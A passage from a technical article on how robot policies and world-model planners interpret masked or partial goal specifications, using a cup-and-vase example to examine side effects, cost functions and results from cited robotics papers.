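Once the robot is holding the vase, its state matches only the 100 demonstrations that ended with the vase on the shelf, so it puts the vase there without making this choice again at every step. It shelves the vase in about one run in ten and leaves it alone in the rest.

The policy does what people in the data did, which fits none of the three readings. A robot that treated the vase as irrelevant would push the cup to save steps, but this one never pushes, because nobody in the data did. A robot that tried to leave things unchanged would never shelve the vase. A robot that tried to infer its user's wishes would look for evidence about that particular user, but this one shelves the vase at the same rate for everyone.

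Always taking the most probable action, instead of sampling, can hide this. The robot will then never shelve the vase, and an observer might conclude that it had learned to leave masked objects alone. If 600 of the 1,000 demonstrators had shelved the vase, the same robot would shelve it every time.

A policy trained with random masks also learns to treat a mask as no evidence of what the user wants. One user may mask the vase because she would be glad to have it moved, while another's software may have cropped it out by accident. Both users will find it on the shelf one time in ten. To learn the difference, the policy would need training masks that people had drawn for a reason, and recordings of what they then wanted done.

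Marking the vase with a 1 only partly protects it, because hindsight relabelling gives the same goal to demonstrations where the person was careful and those where the person was lucky. Suppose that in another 200 demonstrations, half the people lift the cup well clear of the vase. The other half carry it low and have an even chance of knocking the vase over. The vase stays at 25 cm in 150 demonstrations, 100 careful and 50 lucky. A policy whose goal shows the vase at 25 cm will therefore carry the cup low a third of the time and knock the vase over in one run in six, compared with one in four if the vase were masked.

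### Averaging choices and averaging movements

The derivation averages probabilities, which is safe if the robot then picks one course of action. Some networks instead output a single movement and learn by minimizing its squared error, which is lowest at the average of the demonstrated movements. If half the demonstrators steered left around the vase and half steered right, the average movement goes straight toward the vase.

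Some evidence comes from robot navigation. In *NoMaD*, Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a policy that could drive a mobile robot towards a place shown in a photograph, or explore when given none. The network turns the goal image into a *token*, a list of numbers that later layers can use. In half the training examples, the designers blocked those layers from using it. (They wrote 1 for a hidden goal and 0 for a visible one, the reverse of the convention used here.) The training data covered more than 100 hours of driving by several kinds of robot.

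NoMaD chooses movements with a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a short path. Different random numbers can lead to different paths, so at a junction the robot may turn left on one attempt and right on the next. Sridhar and colleagues compared NoMaD with two other policies that used goal masking. One predicted a single path, and the other built its path by choosing movements one at a time from a fixed set.

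| Policy with goal masking | Success at exploring | Collisions per run | Success at reaching a known place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 50% | 1.0 | 30% |
| Path from a menu of movements | 90% | 2.0 | 60% |
| Diffusion (NoMaD) | 98% | 0.2 | 90% |

Sridhar and colleagues think the single-path policy did badly because it could not represent several good routes at once. The success rates fit that explanation, but the collisions fit it less well. The policy that chose from a set of movements could in principle represent several routes, though in practice it mostly predicted one, and it crashed twice as often as the single-path policy.

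Hiding the goal in half the training examples does not seem to have reduced NoMaD's performance. Its success rate matched that of a diffusion policy trained only to explore (98%) and that of an earlier policy trained only to reach goals (92%).

The averaging formula explains why hiding the goal makes this robot explore. When the goal is hidden, the policy averages over everywhere the robots in the data went from a similar spot, so it follows corridors and takes turns. If those robots had mostly been parking, it would park instead. The exploration results also depended on a separate planner, which kept a map of where the robot had been and steered it towards unexplored places. NoMaD hides either all of the goal or none of it, so its results don't show what a policy does when the cup is visible and the vase is masked.

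*MaskedMimic* (Tessler, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is closer to that case. It controls a simulated human body, and a user can specify targets for only some parts of it, such as the head and hands. One controller first learned to follow complete recorded motions, then a second learned to copy it while random parts of the target were missing. If the user specifies only the hands, the second controller gives the legs a plausible motion for a person whose hands move that way. For example, the simulated body shifts its feet when reaching for a high shelf, as a person would, even though the user left the feet free. One would expect this from averaging over complete motions. It works well for a body because the parts move together in regular ways, but a cup's position is much less useful for inferring where a vase should be.

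### Maximizing a masked reward

In reinforcement learning, if the reward is based on the masked distance with a small penalty for each step, the policy gets no extra reward for copying the 900 people who lifted the cup. Its objective, like that of a planner minimizing the same total, doesn't include the vase, so it learns to push the cup.

*C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) shows where the indifference comes from, because its algorithm has no hand-written reward. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability C that a given state came from the future that follows a state s and an action a, rather than from a random point in the data. The ratio C/(1 − C) is the likelihood of that state after s and a, relative to its likelihood in the data overall, so C = 0.8 means it is four times as likely. The policy picks the action that makes the goal most likely, counting near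 futures more heavily than distant ones.

For a partial goal, the user supplies a function called *crop*, which keeps only the relevant coordinates. If it keeps the cup's position c and drops the vase's position v, the classifier estimates a *marginal* probability, which adds up all the futures with the cup in the right place:

$$p(c = 40 \mid s, a) = \sum_v p(c = 40,\, v \mid s, a).$$

Suppose each step into the future counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the cup stays where the robot puts it. Then a plan that gets the cup to 40 cm in N steps makes that position worth 0.9^N.

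| Plan | Cup at 40 cm and vase at 25 cm | Cup at 40 cm and vase at 45 cm | Cup at 40 cm, vase cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, 7 steps | 0.478 | 0 | 0.478 |
| Push, 4 steps | 0 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

The robot lifts the cup when given the complete goal, which puts the vase at 25 cm, but pushes the cup when the vase is cropped out. The sum includes both futures in which the vase moved and futures in which it didn't, without distinguishing between them.

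Masked imitation also sums over hidden contents, and both methods can use later states in a trajectory as goals. But an imitating policy reproduces the mixture of actions in the data, so if one recorded trajectory in a hundred pushes the cup into the vase, the policy will do so in about one run in a hundred. Eysenbach and colleagues' algorithm can use old data to estimate the results of a different policy, and then selects the best action. If its estimates are accurate, it will push the cup into the vase every time, so careless behaviour that is rare in the data can become routine.

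In the original example, with the same goal image and the same 0 over the vase, the training method and the rule for choosing actions can lead to three different results:

| Training and choice of action | What happens to the vase |
|---|---|
| Imitation, sampling from the learned probabilities | It stays in 90% of runs and goes on the shelf in 10% |
| Imitation, always taking the most probable action | It stays at 25 cm |
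| Reward for the cup's position, with a cost per step | The cup pushes it to 45 cm |
| The same reward plus a large enough penalty for moving the vase | It stays at 25 cm |

The second and last rows look the same here, but they would differ if most people had shelved the vase. The imitating robot would then shelve it too, while the robot with the penalty would still avoid moving it.

### Policies with a mask over the target

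In the object-mask policies described earlier, white pixels show where the target object is now, and zeros cover everything else. These systems use reinforcement learning, so what they learn about the zeros depends on the reward.

The reaching experiments in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* used two rewards. One falls with the distance between the gripper and the target and adds a bonus of 5 when the gripper gets within 10 cm. The other needs no distances. It grows with the fraction R′ of the camera image that the mask covers:

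$$R^{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1.$$

Because the camera is on the arm, the target looks larger as the gripper approaches. The reward is about 0.24 when the mask covers 5% of the image and 0.76 when it covers 20%. As in the pick-up experiment, the reward has no term for the other objects, though they could affect the mask by hiding the target or confusing the detector.

*Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* also rewarded the robot based on its distance from the target. The first two rows below are from that paper, and the rest are from the later one. The last column shows the best alternative way to specify the target, where the papers tested one.

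| Test | What counts as success | With a target mask | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, familiar objects | One side of the gripper touches the target | 89% | 62% (picture of the object) |
| Grasping, new objects | The same | 90% | 28% (picture of the object) |
| Reaching, familiar objects | Gripper within 10 cm | 99.9% | 98.9% (exact position) |
| Reaching, new objects | The same | 99.9% | 98.8% (exact position) |
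| Reaching with a real arm, familiar objects | Gripper within 15 cm | 96% | Not compared |
| Reaching with a real arm, new objects | The same | 92% in each of two sets | Not compared |

These are strong results for finding a target, especially one the robot has never seen, but they don't show that the robot leaves other objects alone. A robot can bring its gripper within 10 cm of a banana after sweeping two other objects off the table, and it can touch the target with one side of the gripper by bumping into it. Both papers' main results concern the target, and neither paper reports how far the other objects moved. In the later paper's pick-up test, nine of eleven training runs produced a policy that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Recording where the other objects on the table ended up would have been useful.

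The same paper also shows that what a blank mask means to a policy depends entirely on training. In the pick-up task, the designers replaced the mask with an all-zero one as soon as both fingers touched the target. From then on the arm earned reward by lifting, so the blank mask became part of the cue to lift. In a separate test, a wheeled robot had to find a coloured sticker on a wall. Its mask was made by filtering the camera image by colour, so it was blank whenever the sticker was out of view, and the robot learned to turn around and look. In NoMaD, the absence of a goal leads to exploration.

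A robot can also learn to pursue the mask instead of the object. In one real-world test, the detector Grounding DINO often marked things that were not the target. The arm learned to seek reward from those false masks and failed to reach the real targets. Another detector, Detic, worked much better in the same set-up. Using a detector to mark protected objects would probably cause similar trouble, since a vase that the detector misses gets no protection.

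### Predicting the hidden part

A system can also try to fill in the missing part of the goal. *LaVA-Man* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to do this with pairs of images from before and after a task. The network receives the whole first image, a written instruction such as which object to put in which box, and a few small patches of the second image. It has to predict the rest of the second image. The 120,000 training examples came from simulation and from the first and last frames of videos of real robots.

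Hiding 95% of the second image worked best. When less was hidden, the visible patches revealed too much of the answer. When everything was hidden, training had trouble converging. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the future. The start image and instruction leave several outcomes possible, and even a few patches of the final image help show which one occurred.

During use, nobody has the final image, so the network receives a completely masked one. It predicts a goal image and passes it to the part of the system that chooses the robot's movements. After further training on demonstrations, this system averaged 81% on ten simulated tabletop tasks, against 73% for the strongest alternative. This suggests that predicting the goal image helps a robot act on an instruction.

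For a masked vase, the prediction would again depend on the training data. The network learns by minimizing squared error in each pixel, which makes the best prediction an average. Suppose the vase has a brightness of 200 and the background 100, and the vase stays at 25 cm in 90% of the training examples and goes on the shelf in the rest. The network should predict 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190 where the vase stands, and 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100 = 110 at its place on the shelf. The image would show a slightly faded vase on the table and a very faint one on the shelf. Zhu and colleagues report that their predictions are blurry, but they describe this as a known weakness of the general method and don't connect it with uncertainty about particular objects.

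Most objects stay where they are during most tasks, so a filled-in image would usually resemble the starting scene outside the task area. In practice, that could come close to the leave-unchanged reading. But the resemblance would depend on the training videos, and it could fail for objects that people usually tidy away. If a designer then gave the predicted image to a robot as its complete goal, the robot would try to reproduce any errors in it. For example, if the network mistakenly placed a vase at 30 cm, the robot would try to move the vase there.

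### How the network learns that something is missing

A policy has to recognize a masked region before it can respond to it. The simplest encoding paints the region black by setting each hidden pixel to 0. But black objects in the goal image also have pixels of 0, so the network can't distinguish "a black vase should stand here" from "this part is unspecified" using the painted image alone. The block-lifting example has the same ambiguity, since a height of zero could mean either the tabletop or an unspecified height.

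The mistake is worse if the policy was trained only on complete goal images. In the data from the first example, every goal image without a vase at 25 cm comes from one of the 100 demonstrations in which someone put the vase on the shelf. If a user paints black over the vase to mean "ignore the vase", the image also shows no vase at 25 cm, and the closest training examples may be those in which the goal was to remove the vase. The user could therefore raise the chance that the robot shelves the vase from one in ten to near certainty.

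A *separate mask channel* removes the ambiguity by giving the network the mask as a second image alongside the painted one. A specified black pixel becomes the pair (0, 1) and an unspecified one becomes (0, 0). The object-mask policies add their target masks this way. Each camera frame has three colour channels and one mask channel, and the policy receives the three latest frames together, for a total of 12 channels. The extra channel is useful only if the mask varied during training, because a network that saw only 1s had no examples from which to learn what a 0 means.

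A *learned token* is a list of numbers, adjusted during training, that replaces each hidden patch. Such tokens are common in networks that reconstruct masked images, the family LaVA-Man belongs to. The token is unlikely to resemble any real patch, so the network can easily recognize it.

A *null goal* means that the policy has no goal. The designer can represent it with a special token or, as in NoMaD, block the goal input, which avoids having to choose a stand-in value. The same technique could hide individual patches of a goal image, provided the designer blocks them before their contents mix with those of the visible patches. Otherwise, the numbers that describe the visible cup may still contain traces of the hidden vase.

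Sridhar and colleagues compared NoMaD, which hides the goal by blocking the network from consulting it, with three other versions. NoMaD succeeded in 98% of runs. Two of the others used a different type of image network and randomly dropped the numbers that represented the goal, and they succeeded in 52% and 68% of runs. The third blocked the network from consulting the goal's patches and succeeded in 32%. All three also processed images differently from NoMaD, so the comparison can't show which way of hiding the goal is best.

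These encodings only let the policy detect that part of the goal is missing. Its training determines which reading it adopts and what it does next.

### Hiding the goal and hiding the object

So far only the goal was masked, so the robot could still see the vase on the table but had no information about where it should end up. Some systems also remove objects from the robot's *observation*, usually to keep clutter from interfering with the task. If the vase is removed this way, the robot has no information that it exists.

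If software erases the vase from the camera image, the policy can't distinguish a table with a vase from a table without one, so it must behave the same way in both cases. Suppose it learned from people who pushed the cup when the table was clear and lifted it when the vase was in the way. The edited image always shows a clear table, so the policy pushes the cup into the vase whenever the vase is in the way. A policy with a masked goal but an unedited camera image would have lifted the cup, as the people did.

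*LENS* does this kind of editing. Liao, Holladay and colleagues (2026), in *LENS*, used a language model that can interpret images to decide which objects matter for a task, and removed the others from the description given to three kinds of robot controller. What removal means varies a good deal between them:

- A planner that searches for a sequence of picks and places keeps the removed objects as fixed obstacles. It can't choose to move them, but it still checks its paths for collisions with them.
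- A controller that pushes objects by predicting contact forces leaves the removed objects out of its model, along with any contact with them.
- A vision-language-action model, a learned policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction, receives an image with the removed objects painted out.

So the planner comes close to the leave-unchanged reading, at least when its model of the scene is accurate. The other two can hit the removed objects because they have no representation of them.

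Removing clutter helped the learned policy complete its tasks. In simulation, extra bowls lowered its success rate from 85% to 50%, and painting out the irrelevant ones raised it to 69%. Liao and colleagues also tested a real arm, which had to put one of several toy fruits in a bowl, with ten trials for each of four fruits. The samples are small, but the average success rate was 45% with the editing and 5% without it.

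Liao and colleagues report success rates and running times, not how often the robot touched the objects it could no longer see. Such contact may matter. When they tested the pushing controller on a real robot, it succeeded in 80% of trials, but many of those successes came only after a failure had prompted the language model to choose again. They suggest that the first choice may have removed objects whose contacts were relevant. The system detects such a mistake only if it makes the task fail. For example, if the robot knocks a vase it can no longer see off the table but still delivers the cup, the language model isn't prompted to choose again.

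*TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) lets the policy learn what to ignore. It describes the scene as a list of numbers s, such as the positions of objects, and multiplies s by a learned matrix M before the policy uses it. The weights in each row of M add up to 1, so giving more weight to one number means giving less to the others. The only training signal is how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, so numbers that don't help with that tend to lose weight.

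Suppose one row gives the cup's position a weight of 0.98 and the vase's position a weight of 0.02. Moving the cup 20 cm changes the result by 19.6, while moving the vase 20 cm changes it by 0.4. The policy therefore barely responds to the vase's position. This is useful if the vase is just a distraction, because the policy won't fail when somebody puts the vase in an unfamiliar place.

The method assumes that the demonstrator would act the same way wherever the irrelevant objects were. A footnote adds that the clutter must not interfere with grasping, because Parekh and colleagues treat it as a source of misleading correlations, not as an obstruction. The vase at 25 cm breaks this assumption because people lift the cup to avoid it. If many demonstrations show such detours, the vase's position helps to predict the actions and should keep some weight. If only a few do, the competition between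 weights may remove it. Whether the vase matters when the robot slides a cup along a table also depends on where the vase is, but M is the same in every situation. Parekh and colleagues defend this by arguing that relevance depends on the structure of the task.

The paper's abstract gives an improvement of at least 30% over other methods in unfamiliar scenes, but its introduction gives about 9%, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Both figures measure task performance, not contact with the blocks the robot ignores. Contact would be worth measuring because the simulated tasks scatter the blocks within 10 cm of a central point, where the arm could easily brush against one while reaching for another.

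A designer can make a policy ignore an object's appearance without making the object invisible. For instance, software could replace each irrelevant bowl in the image with a plain grey block of the same size. The policy could no longer confuse the bowl with the target, but it would still detect an obstacle. The policy would first need some training with grey blocks, or they might distract it like any other unfamiliar object.

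## What planners with a world model do with a masked goal

A policy has to learn during training what a masked goal means, but a planner with a world model can use a mask that was absent from training. The mask changes only the cost function the planner uses to compare outcomes, and a designer can rewrite that function without retraining anything. However, the planner compares latents, and it is often unclear which numbers in a latent represent a given object, such as a vase.

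### From a goal image to a plan

*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) gives a compact account of the usual method. An encoder turns the goal image into a latent z_g and the present camera image into another. A predictor then takes the present latent and a candidate sequence of actions, and works out step by step the latent ẑ_T that should result. The cost of the sequence is

$$\|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2,$$

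and the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. Nothing else affects the ranking.

Most of these planners search with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws random action sequences, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch near them. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines planners that run 30 rounds of 300 sequences on a block-pushing task, for a total of 9,000 predicted outcomes per plan. Their encoder divides the image into 256 patches (16 × 16) and gives each its own code. The planners measure how far each predicted outcome is from the goal by comparing the codes patch by patch and adding a tenth of the squared error in the robot's own state, such as its position.

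Suppose the cup covers 4 patches of such a grid in the camera image and the vase covers 6. The error is the number of patches that differ from the goal image, which shows the cup at 40 cm and the vase where it now stands. If the cup stays at 10 cm, 8 patches differ, 4 where the cup still is and 4 where it should be. Displacing the vase makes 12 patches differ, 6 where it should be and 6 where it ends up.

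| Final scene | Cost over all 256 patches | Cost over the cup's 8 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has moved | 8 | 8 |
| Cup at 40 cm, vase displaced | 12 | 0 |
| Cup at 40 cm, vase in place | 0 | 0 |

The planner without a mask lifts the cup if the robot can. If the cup is too heavy to lift and can only reach 40 cm by displacing the vase, the bottom row is unavailable, and this planner leaves both objects alone because 8 is less than 12. With a mask that marks only the cup's patches, the planner pushes the cup and displaces the vase.

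Whether the planner pushes the vase aside depends on how much of the image the vase fills. Displacing a slimmer vase that covers 3 patches would add only 6 to the cost, so the planner would push it aside. The cost also penalizes moving the vase from its position in the goal image, which may be a week out of date.

With the mask, lifting and pushing tie at 0. The earlier examples broke this tie with a penalty for each step, but the basic latent cost has none. The choice then depends on which plan the search happens to find, and random movement sequences probably include more pushes than successful grasps.

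### What the distance rewards

The robot's arm usually fills more of the picture than the cup does. Suppose the arm covers 30 patches and the goal photograph shows it parked at the side. Reaching for the cup can then make up to 60 patches wrong. If the planner plans too few steps ahead to move the cup and park the arm again, it gets the fewest wrong patches by keeping the arm parked, which leaves 8 wrong.

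Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, using Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They placed the arm and the object independently in 30 arrangements per task, then compared a hand 5 cm out of place with an object that missed its target by the margin separating success from failure. With the codes that a released planner uses, the hand error added 2.6 to 14 times as much to the measured distance from the goal as the object error did, across all nine object tasks. With raw pixels, it added 6.3 to 35 times as much. The robot's patches filled about half of the image but accounted for 72 to 79% of the measured distance.

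To rule out prediction errors, they let the planner try its candidate sequences in a copy of the simulator, but it still solved none of the 72 episodes that involved an object. The codes did contain the object's position, since a simple linear calculation on them located the object to within the success threshold. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) similarly concludes that, when a planner failed on a simple task, the latents had kept the relevant information but the distance between them reflected it poorly.

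Planning worked much better with a closer target. When Sakib and colleagues replaced the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, the planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes with the same cost function. Matching the recorded arm pose tends to move the object as it moved in the recording. A planner that follows such frames would probably treat the vase as the demonstrator did. For example, if the demonstrator lifted the cup, every target frame shows the arm above the vase and the vase at 25 cm.

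Jia and colleagues' results on Meta-World seem to contradict the finding that the distance is at fault. When they computed the cost from the images the robot actually reached, a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one in about 94% of comparisons. The figure was 54%, close to chance, when they used the predicted outcomes instead, so they blame the predictions.

But their goals were only 30 steps away, and full success required both the hand and the object to end within 5 cm of their goals. A distance that mostly measures the arm's pose should do well on that test. In the standard version of the benchmark, with the goal 100 steps away, they examined 44 failures and found that an expert's opening actions never had a lower planning cost than the planner's own candidates. The two studies are therefore compatible, because whole-image distance is a fair guide when the goal is near and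 includes the arm, but a poor one when the user wants only the object moved.

Whether better predictions would help also depends on the task. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) carried out the action sequences that remained at the end of a small search and scored the planner's top-ranked one on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than random. In a maze, the planner scored 0.61 with predicted outcomes and 0.06 with real ones. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, it scored 0.58 with predicted outcomes and 0.53 with real ones, so even perfect predictions would have left most of the errors.

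A planner can make these errors and still succeed often. After a full-sized search in the maze, the top-ranked sequence succeeded in 75.7% of episodes, and a random one of the sequences left at the end of the same search succeeded in 76.9%. The earlier rounds had already removed most of the bad sequences. An unchanged success rate after adding a goal mask therefore doesn't show that the mask had no effect on what the robot did. Checking for an effect requires looking at the plans the robot chose and what else it moved.

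### Where a mask can go

With a code for each patch, the masked distance from earlier becomes

$$D_m = \sum_{i=1}^{256} m_i\,\|\hat z_i - z_{g,i}\|^2.$$

Some models instead compress the whole image into one vector. A mask over the vase can't be applied to this vector because its entries don't correspond to places in the image, and a single entry may depend on the cup, the vase and the lighting together.

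Each patch code corresponds to a place in the image, but it also carries information about the rest of the image. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *DDP-WM* that, in widely used encoders, moving an object causes slight changes in the codes of patches whose pixels stay the same. Suppose displacing the vase adds 0.02 to the cost of each of the cup's 8 patches. Pushing then has a cost of 0.16 and lifting a cost of 0, so the planner lifts the cup even though the mask excludes the vase. This effect protects the vase only by chance, and in another scene it could favour the push.

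A designer could instead paint grey over the vase in the goal photograph before encoding it. The planner can't do the same to a predicted outcome, which exists only as latents, so it compares a predicted vase with the code for a grey rectangle. Suppose the vase covers six patches, and a patch of vase differs from grey by 1 while a patch of bare table differs by 0.5. Leaving the vase in place then gives a total difference of 6, and carrying it out of the camera's view gives 3. The planner therefore favors removing the vase, even though the user wanted the robot to ignore it. The encoder's training data may also have contained no photographs with grey rectangles, in which case its codes for the surrounding patches, including the cup's, may be unreliable.

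Weighting the patches after encoding is safer because the encoder receives an ordinary photograph. If part of the photograph is missing, something still has to fill the gap, but the fill can then affect the cost only by changing the codes of neighbouring patches.

Yin and colleagues used this kind of weighting. Their planner makes its own mask by comparing the current camera image with the goal image and assigning a 1 to the regions where they differ, then counts errors only in those regions. On Push-T, the mask raised the success rate from 90% to 98%, and from 62% to 70% in a version with a cruder model of the background. Counting errors in only part of the image can therefore help a planner finish its task. But Push-T has only one block, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to other objects.

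In the table scene, this automatic mask would give the vase a 0 because the vase already stands exactly where the goal image shows it. The planner could push it away with almost no penalty. Once the vase has moved, the images differ in 12 more patches. If the planner then makes a new mask, that mask will include the vase, and putting the vase back will lower the penalty. The mask therefore leaves out objects that are already in the right place, which most need protection, until the robot has disturbed them.

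Even a well-drawn patch mask gives the planner little guidance on the way to the goal. With the cup's old and new places marked, the cost falls from 8 to 4 as soon as the cup leaves the 10 cm mark, whether it has reached 30 cm or fallen on the floor. The cost falls to 0 only when the cup reaches its new place. Real codes change more gradually, but the problem may help to explain a result in *DOCK* (2026), which compared several ways of using a mask over the target object. In images without the robot, weighting patch distances by the mask brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the codes of the patches that the object covers, and comparing the averages, worked best among the costs built on an unmodified encoder. Unlike a patch mask, that average follows the object as it moves.

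A planner can also learn which differences matter. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) studies navigation, where the ordinary distance can favour a spot that looks close to the goal but is behind a wall. The paper adds a small network that transforms each patch code before the comparison, trained so that the cost falls over the course of a successful run. Success rose from 54% to 98% in a room divided by a wall, and from 82% to 96% in a maze.

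In the table example, this training would count whatever happened in successful runs as progress. Suppose the goal image showed the vase in its place, but the robot often succeeded by shoving it aside. The vase would then be out of position in the later moments, which the training counts as better. To score those moments correctly, the network would have to learn to discount the vase, in effect applying a mask that nobody drew.

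### Comparing objects instead of patches

Some world models divide a scene into *slots*, each a latent code for one object or for the background. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) plans with such a model. It encodes the goal image as a set of slots and predicts the slots that a sequence of actions would produce. It then pairs predicted slots with goal slots to minimize the total distance, and adds up the squared distances between the two slots in each pair.

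Every slot counts toward the error, so the planner tries to match the vase to the goal image even if the user cares only about the cup. But it may weigh the cup against the vase differently than the patch planner did. If slot codes behaved like positions, leaving the cup 30 cm from its target would give a squared error of 30² = 900, and pushing the vase 20 cm would give 20² = 400. If pushing the vase were the only way to get the cup to 40 cm, the slot planner would push it, whereas the patch planner stayed put. Position error grows with each object's distance from where it should be, while patch error depended only on how much of the picture was wrong. Slot codes also include appearance, so a real slot planner might push the vase or leave it alone.

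Spieler and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks with 50 episodes each. Planning from slots beat a version of the same system without object codes, narrowly in Meta-World and clearly on the harder tasks.

| Task | Slot codes | No object codes | Areas the objects cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 64% | 62% | 58% |
| Pull a lever | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Stack blocks | 42% | 20% | 30% |
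| Fit a square nut on a peg | 22% | 4% | 10% |

The last column replaces the distance between slot codes with the difference in the image areas the objects occupy. This cost function favours the background and large objects, the same problem that arises with patches.

A patch-based planner, DINO-WM, solved no episodes in any of the four tasks, but the comparison is less fair than it looks because Slot-MPC began each search from the suggestion of a policy trained on demonstrations. Without that policy, Slot-MPC also scored 0% on the two harder tasks, while the policy alone scored 36% and 18% on those tasks. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) describes another slot-based planner, which reached a success rate of 88.67% with about 1% as many latent numbers as a patch-based model, though the patch-based model did slightly better. Hiding one object at a time while training the slot-based planner's predictor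 raised its success rate from 76% to 88.67%. Such training teaches the model how objects affect one another, but not which objects in a goal are optional.

In principle, slots make a goal mask much easier to apply. The designer can let the vase go anywhere by leaving its pair out of the sum, or keep it in place by comparing its predicted slot with its slot in the starting scene. Both choices apply to the vase itself rather than to a region of the picture. Spieler and colleagues gave their planner images of the completed task, so how well this would work with their learned slots is still unknown.

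A vase hidden behind a cereal box in the goal image causes more trouble, because the goal has no slot for it but the robot's present view does. The pairing still has to match every predicted slot with something, perhaps an empty slot, so the vase adds to the cost for as long as the camera can see it. The planner could then lower the cost by pushing the vase behind the box. To avoid this, a designer has to pair only the objects that the goal specifies and leave the remaining predicted slots unmatched.

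An earlier approach leaves out the unnamed objects from the start. Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, rewarded a simulated robot with the negative distance between one named object and its target:

$$r_t = -\|p^{\text{object}}_t - p^{\text{target}}\|.$$

The system took the object's position to be the centre of the area it covered in the camera image. A user could give the target as coordinates or as a picture. The robot learned a policy by practising inside its world model instead of searching for a new plan each time, but the reward raises the same issue as a planner's cost. It falls to −30 if the cup stays 10 cm from the target and rises to 0 when the cup arrives, whatever has happened to the vase. The reward also doesn't depend on the arm's final pose, which Ferraro and colleagues intended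 because they had noticed that matching a whole-scene latent prioritises the robot's pose over small objects.

So the same change that lets the planner ignore the arm's pose in the goal image also lets it move the vase without penalty. If the goal is defined over objects, the designer can give the arm weight 0, the cup at its target weight 1, and the vase at its starting position some positive weight. With image patches, the designer can't always weight the arm and vase separately, because the arm may pass in front of the vase and a single patch can then contain both.

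### Whether the model can foresee the damage

A cost function can protect the vase only if the model predicts what will happen to it, but some designers deliberately train models to predict less. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, argued that a model of limited size wastes capacity on details irrelevant to the task. Their model receives the present image and the goal image, and predicts the difference between the future scene and the goal. In their simulated tests, planning with this model worked better than planning with one trained to predict everything.

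With a complete goal image, such a model need not miss damage elsewhere. If the goal shows the vase at 25 cm and the push moves it to 45 cm, the correct prediction includes a 20 cm difference for the vase. The vase is part of the goal, so harming it takes the scene further from the goal.

The training data has a subtler weakness. Nair and colleagues used hindsight relabelling, so a recording of a push that displaces the vase would usually come with a goal in which the vase is already displaced. Training would rarely pair that push with a goal in which the vase stays at 25 cm, so the model would have to generalise to predict the damage.

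The argument is much stronger for a masked goal. If training counts only the masked difference, the vase's entry is 0 whatever happens to it, so training doesn't push the model to learn where the vase goes. The model would still have to represent a heavy vase that stops the cup, because that affects the cup's position, but it could leave out a light vase that slides along in front of the cup. A penalty added later for moving the vase would then have no effect, because the model wouldn't predict the vase's movement.

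A model of the full scene avoids this as long as it keeps track of the vase. Ferraro and colleagues found that one such model represented small objects poorly. It learned by reconstructing camera images, in which large objects account for most of the error. When the researchers shrank the target marker to less than 5 pixels across, the model represented it poorly and the robot had trouble reaching it. A model meant to predict the whole scene could also miss a small glass at the edge of the table.

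To save computation, Yin and colleagues' model first predicts which parts of the image an action will change, concentrates on those, and makes only a small correction to the rest. Like the STRIPS convention, this fails if the list of changes is incomplete. If the model missed the vase, it would predict that the vase was untouched after a push. Their final version found 98% of the regions that changed in Push-T, but a coarser version found only 52%.

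Searching harder can make such errors more dangerous. Suppose the planner considers 100 pushes that would all move the vase, and for each one the model has an independent 2% chance of wrongly predicting that the vase stays put. The chance that at least one push looks harmless is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A cost that protects the vase will favour those pushes, and a planner that compares thousands of candidates is almost certain to find one. Jia and colleagues observed the general effect in Meta-World, though for the goal rather than bystanders. With one of their two models, quadrupling the search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks but barely changed the number of tasks solved.

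In that setting, the robot did better without the world model. Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 recorded action sequences whose starting and final hand positions best matched the task and had the robot carry out the result. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the robot used a world model to choose among the same 30. The average also put the object itself in the right place more often than the sequence chosen with the model did. Averaging isn't a reliable way to avoid the vase, though, because the average of paths that pass on either side of it would hit it.

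Frequent replanning corrects many mistakes in reaching the goal. In Zhang and Li's maze, success rose from 77% with a single plan to 91% when the robot looked again and replanned along the way. A robot that replans can notice that the cup has stopped at 35 cm and push it further. If the cost includes the vase, the robot can also notice that the vase has moved and may be able to return it to 25 cm, unless it has already fallen off the table.

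## Side effects measured in manipulation tests

Many tests of robot manipulation record only whether the target object ended up in the right place, so a robot could shove a vase aside in every run and still get a perfect score. Tests that also check the other objects show that robots often disturb them.

### What the scores count

A *target-only score* is the share of runs in which the target reaches its goal. A *strict score* also requires everything else to stay in place, within some tolerance, as in the "do no harm" test described earlier. Other tests score success and disturbance separately, and measure disturbance by the distance objects moved or the force of the contact.

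The choice can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the illustrative numbers below, each policy makes 100 attempts to move the cup to 40 cm. Every successful push also moves the vase 20 cm, and failed attempts don't move it.

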